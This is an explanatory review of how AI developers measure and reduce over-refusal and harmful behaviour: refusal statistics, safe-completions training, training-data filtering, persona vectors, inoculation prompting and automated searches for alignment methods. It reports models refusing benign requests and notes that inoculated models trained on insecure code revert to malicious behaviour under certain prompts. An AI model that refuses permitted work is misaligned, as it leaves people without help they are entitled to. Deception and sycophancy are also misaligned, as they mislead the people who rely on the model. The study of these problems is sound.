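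A system-prompt experiment shows a move along the curve more directly. When Cui and colleagues told the 2024 GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, its refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 on the hard safe ones. By these rough figures, its d′ stayed at about 1.4. The same instruction raised Mistral Large's refusals by about 20 points on toxic prompts but only about 10 on safe ones.

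The hard set exaggerates how often models refuse reasonable requests, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts for it that models had refused. They recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use, though its prompts were also written to provoke refusals. Some of the refusals may have been correct. From a comparison with expert labels, the researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed their vote could be toxic. That is up to 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard set contains, and most models would refuse toxic prompts.

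### Over-refusal in recent models

Developers now report much lower rates. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly on subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Opus 4.5 responded safely 99.78% of the time. Because scores on both tests are so close to perfect, the prompts are probably too easy to distinguish recent models from one another.

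On an independent benchmark, Opus 4.5 refused 33% of benign requests, more than 140 times the rate in Anthropic's test. Both tests used the same model, so the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap.

Anthropic reports that its 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and consistently responds safely to single harmful requests. If its over-refusal rate stays as low on difficult prompts, this is a better trade-off than the models of 2023 and 2024 offered.

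In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. A stricter threshold for refusal would produce the same pattern, so this alone doesn't show that the newer model is better at telling the two apart. Security workers would notice the extra refusals, even if the average rate of benign refusals across all subjects stayed low.

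### Training on the safety of the answer

OpenAI's safe-completions training rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, whatever the user's presumed intent. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same design, amount of safety training and data for the rest of their training. One learned to comply or refuse, while the other learned to choose between a full answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal that offers alternatives.

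The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. Another model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and judged whether each answer was safe. It then scored the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, where 1 is a bare refusal and 4 is a complete answer.

Safe-completions training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Most of the measured gain in helpfulness therefore came from giving people with apparently bad intentions something better than a bare refusal, such as a warning or a lawful alternative, which makes the overall gain a poor measure of how much honest users benefited.

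OpenAI also compared o3, which it had trained to refuse, with the GPT-5 reasoning model, which had the new training. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. However, it was more capable overall and had different training data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

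#### Who might lose from partial answers

Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers can hide a loss of help to honest users. When o3 was asked the neutrally phrased question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, it gave the figures in full. GPT-5 withheld them and offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit model without numbers. A professional who needed the figures got less help from GPT-5, but the helpfulness of o3's answer wouldn't have counted if the grader judged that answer unsafe.

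Suppose ten professionals ask such a question. The old model gives four of them full answers, which the grader marks as unsafe, and refuses the other six, scoring 1 point for each refusal. The new model gives all ten a partial answer worth 3 points. The published measure, average helpfulness among safe answers, rises from 1 to 3, but the four people who would have received full answers are worse off. If full answers are worth 4 points and the grader counts every answer, the average rises from 2.2 to 3, a gain of 0.8 points instead of 2.

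A separate human comparison avoids this problem. Three to five reviewers judged pairs of answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. In the controlled experiment, they found the new method's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the older method's 30%. They rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older method's. These totals combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so professionals with dual-use questions could still have got worse answers.

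#### How serious the remaining errors are

The new training also made unsafe answers less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, the two versions were about equally safe, but the new method's safe answers were about half a point more helpful.

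On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the controlled model trained with safe completions gave slightly more unsafe answers than the model trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

Overall, helpfulness rose in the controlled experiment with little or no loss of safety, probably because the model had the option of giving a partial answer. But the test prompts were all related to safety, so the results don't show whether the training affected ordinary work such as coding.

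### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version with documents related to biological threats removed.

The strict version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For another model, a classifier rechecked the documents that the word list flagged in the final phase and cleared almost half of them, which lowered the share discarded to 4.96%.

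Like a filter on user requests, the word list produces false positives because dangerous documents share their vocabulary with ordinary biology. But each mistake does less harm because nobody is waiting for a training document, so O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about topics such as enhanced viruses, using these questions as a harmless substitute for instructions. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second test that scored each answer separately. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

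The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking suppressed more knowledge on the multiple-choice test, but further training on unrelated text quickly undid the effect. The filtered models did not regain the knowledge from such training, and they relearned little from about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This resistance matters for models that anyone can download and retrain.

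#### The effect on legitimate questions

Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general ability, which covered common sense, reading and 53 school and professional subjects outside biology. The researchers also included high-school and college biology to check whether the models could still answer harmless biology questions.

This check excluded virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. Those are the subjects where a vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice missing knowledge. The results therefore support the claim that filtering preserves general ability, but they don't show that it leaves legitimate specialists unaffected.

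The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test of dangerous knowledge. A stronger model might lose more on difficult biology that these models couldn't do even without filtering.

When a question depends on the missing knowledge, filtering keeps the model from helping any user, legitimate or malicious, so it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell them apart.

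The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous knowledge when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but an opportunity for a company that controls access. The company could connect the model to a database of dual-use material only when a vetted researcher is using it, and so wouldn't need to keep a second model for trusted users.

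Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any particular document.

### Training against bad traits

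Developers can work on tendencies more directly. *Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) describes patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. When training data would push a model towards a bad trait, Anthropic added that trait's pattern to the model's activations during training, so the model didn't need to acquire the trait to fit the data. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine.

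The method kept the models' behaviour good after training on data that would otherwise have made it worse, with little or no fall in scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In terms of exam knowledge, this is better than merely making a model more cautious. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model trained against flattery has become needlessly harsh or refuses more requests.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) later used similar patterns, for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy while a model was running. In one model, the best of these reduced the leaning towards sycophantic answers 68% as much as a method designed for sycophancy did, and in another, 98% as much. The sceptic and judge patterns introduced no errors on 16 facts, but a sample this small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 17%. The paper says that the effect on general ability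 remains untested.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses an instruction instead of a pattern. During training on bad examples, the system prompt tells the model to show the unwanted trait. When the researchers removed that prompt after training, the model rarely showed the trait.

The model had still learned the behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The inoculated models behaved well by default, but a system prompt telling them to be malicious easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts about writing code also brought some of it back, even one that asked for secure code. A developer with an innocent coding product could therefore trigger the bad behaviour by accident, and a test without a system prompt would underestimate the risk.

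### Automated searches for better training

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented claims and privacy violations. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes each time and used its scores to choose what to try next.

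For each fault, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, according to Anthropic. That figure is somewhat inflated because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, so the best score partly reflects luck. But for all ten faults, the top methods also beat the original models on a test the agents had never seen. Methods developed against only one test did not generalise in this way.

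The gains also appeared in Petri, a tool that simulates longer conversations to provoke bad behaviour. They persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. So the training probably changed how the models behave, at least in situations similar to the simulated ones.

#### What the capability check could miss

Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on exam questions, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. Anthropic's summary says the successful methods did not degrade capabilities, but the paper is more cautious and says they "largely" preserved capabilities.

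The paper's wording is safer, because a method can pass this check despite a real loss of ability. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model gets 60% right. Each interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of the score, so a method that lowered the score to 52% would still pass. Since the search keeps whichever method scores best on safety, it may select methods that lose some ability but still pass.

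These tests are also easy because they contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse. Separate filters likewise rarely flag mathematics problems, and in both cases a good result is little evidence about false refusals on medical or security questions. A training method that made a model refuse more sensitive requests of every kind, harmful or not, could still pass. This concern applies mainly to methods meant to reduce harmful compliance. Training a model to invent fewer claims would be unlikely to make it refuse virology questions, though it could make the model too hesitant to state facts it would get right.

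In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased refusals of benign requests. They applied the same rule when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten faults, because fixing one fault can worsen another.

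After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method scored 65% on the Petri alignment test, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The experiment is better evidence than the small-model results that such training does little harm to benign use, because the researchers looked for extra refusals as well as lost ability. They did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer might need before releasing the model.
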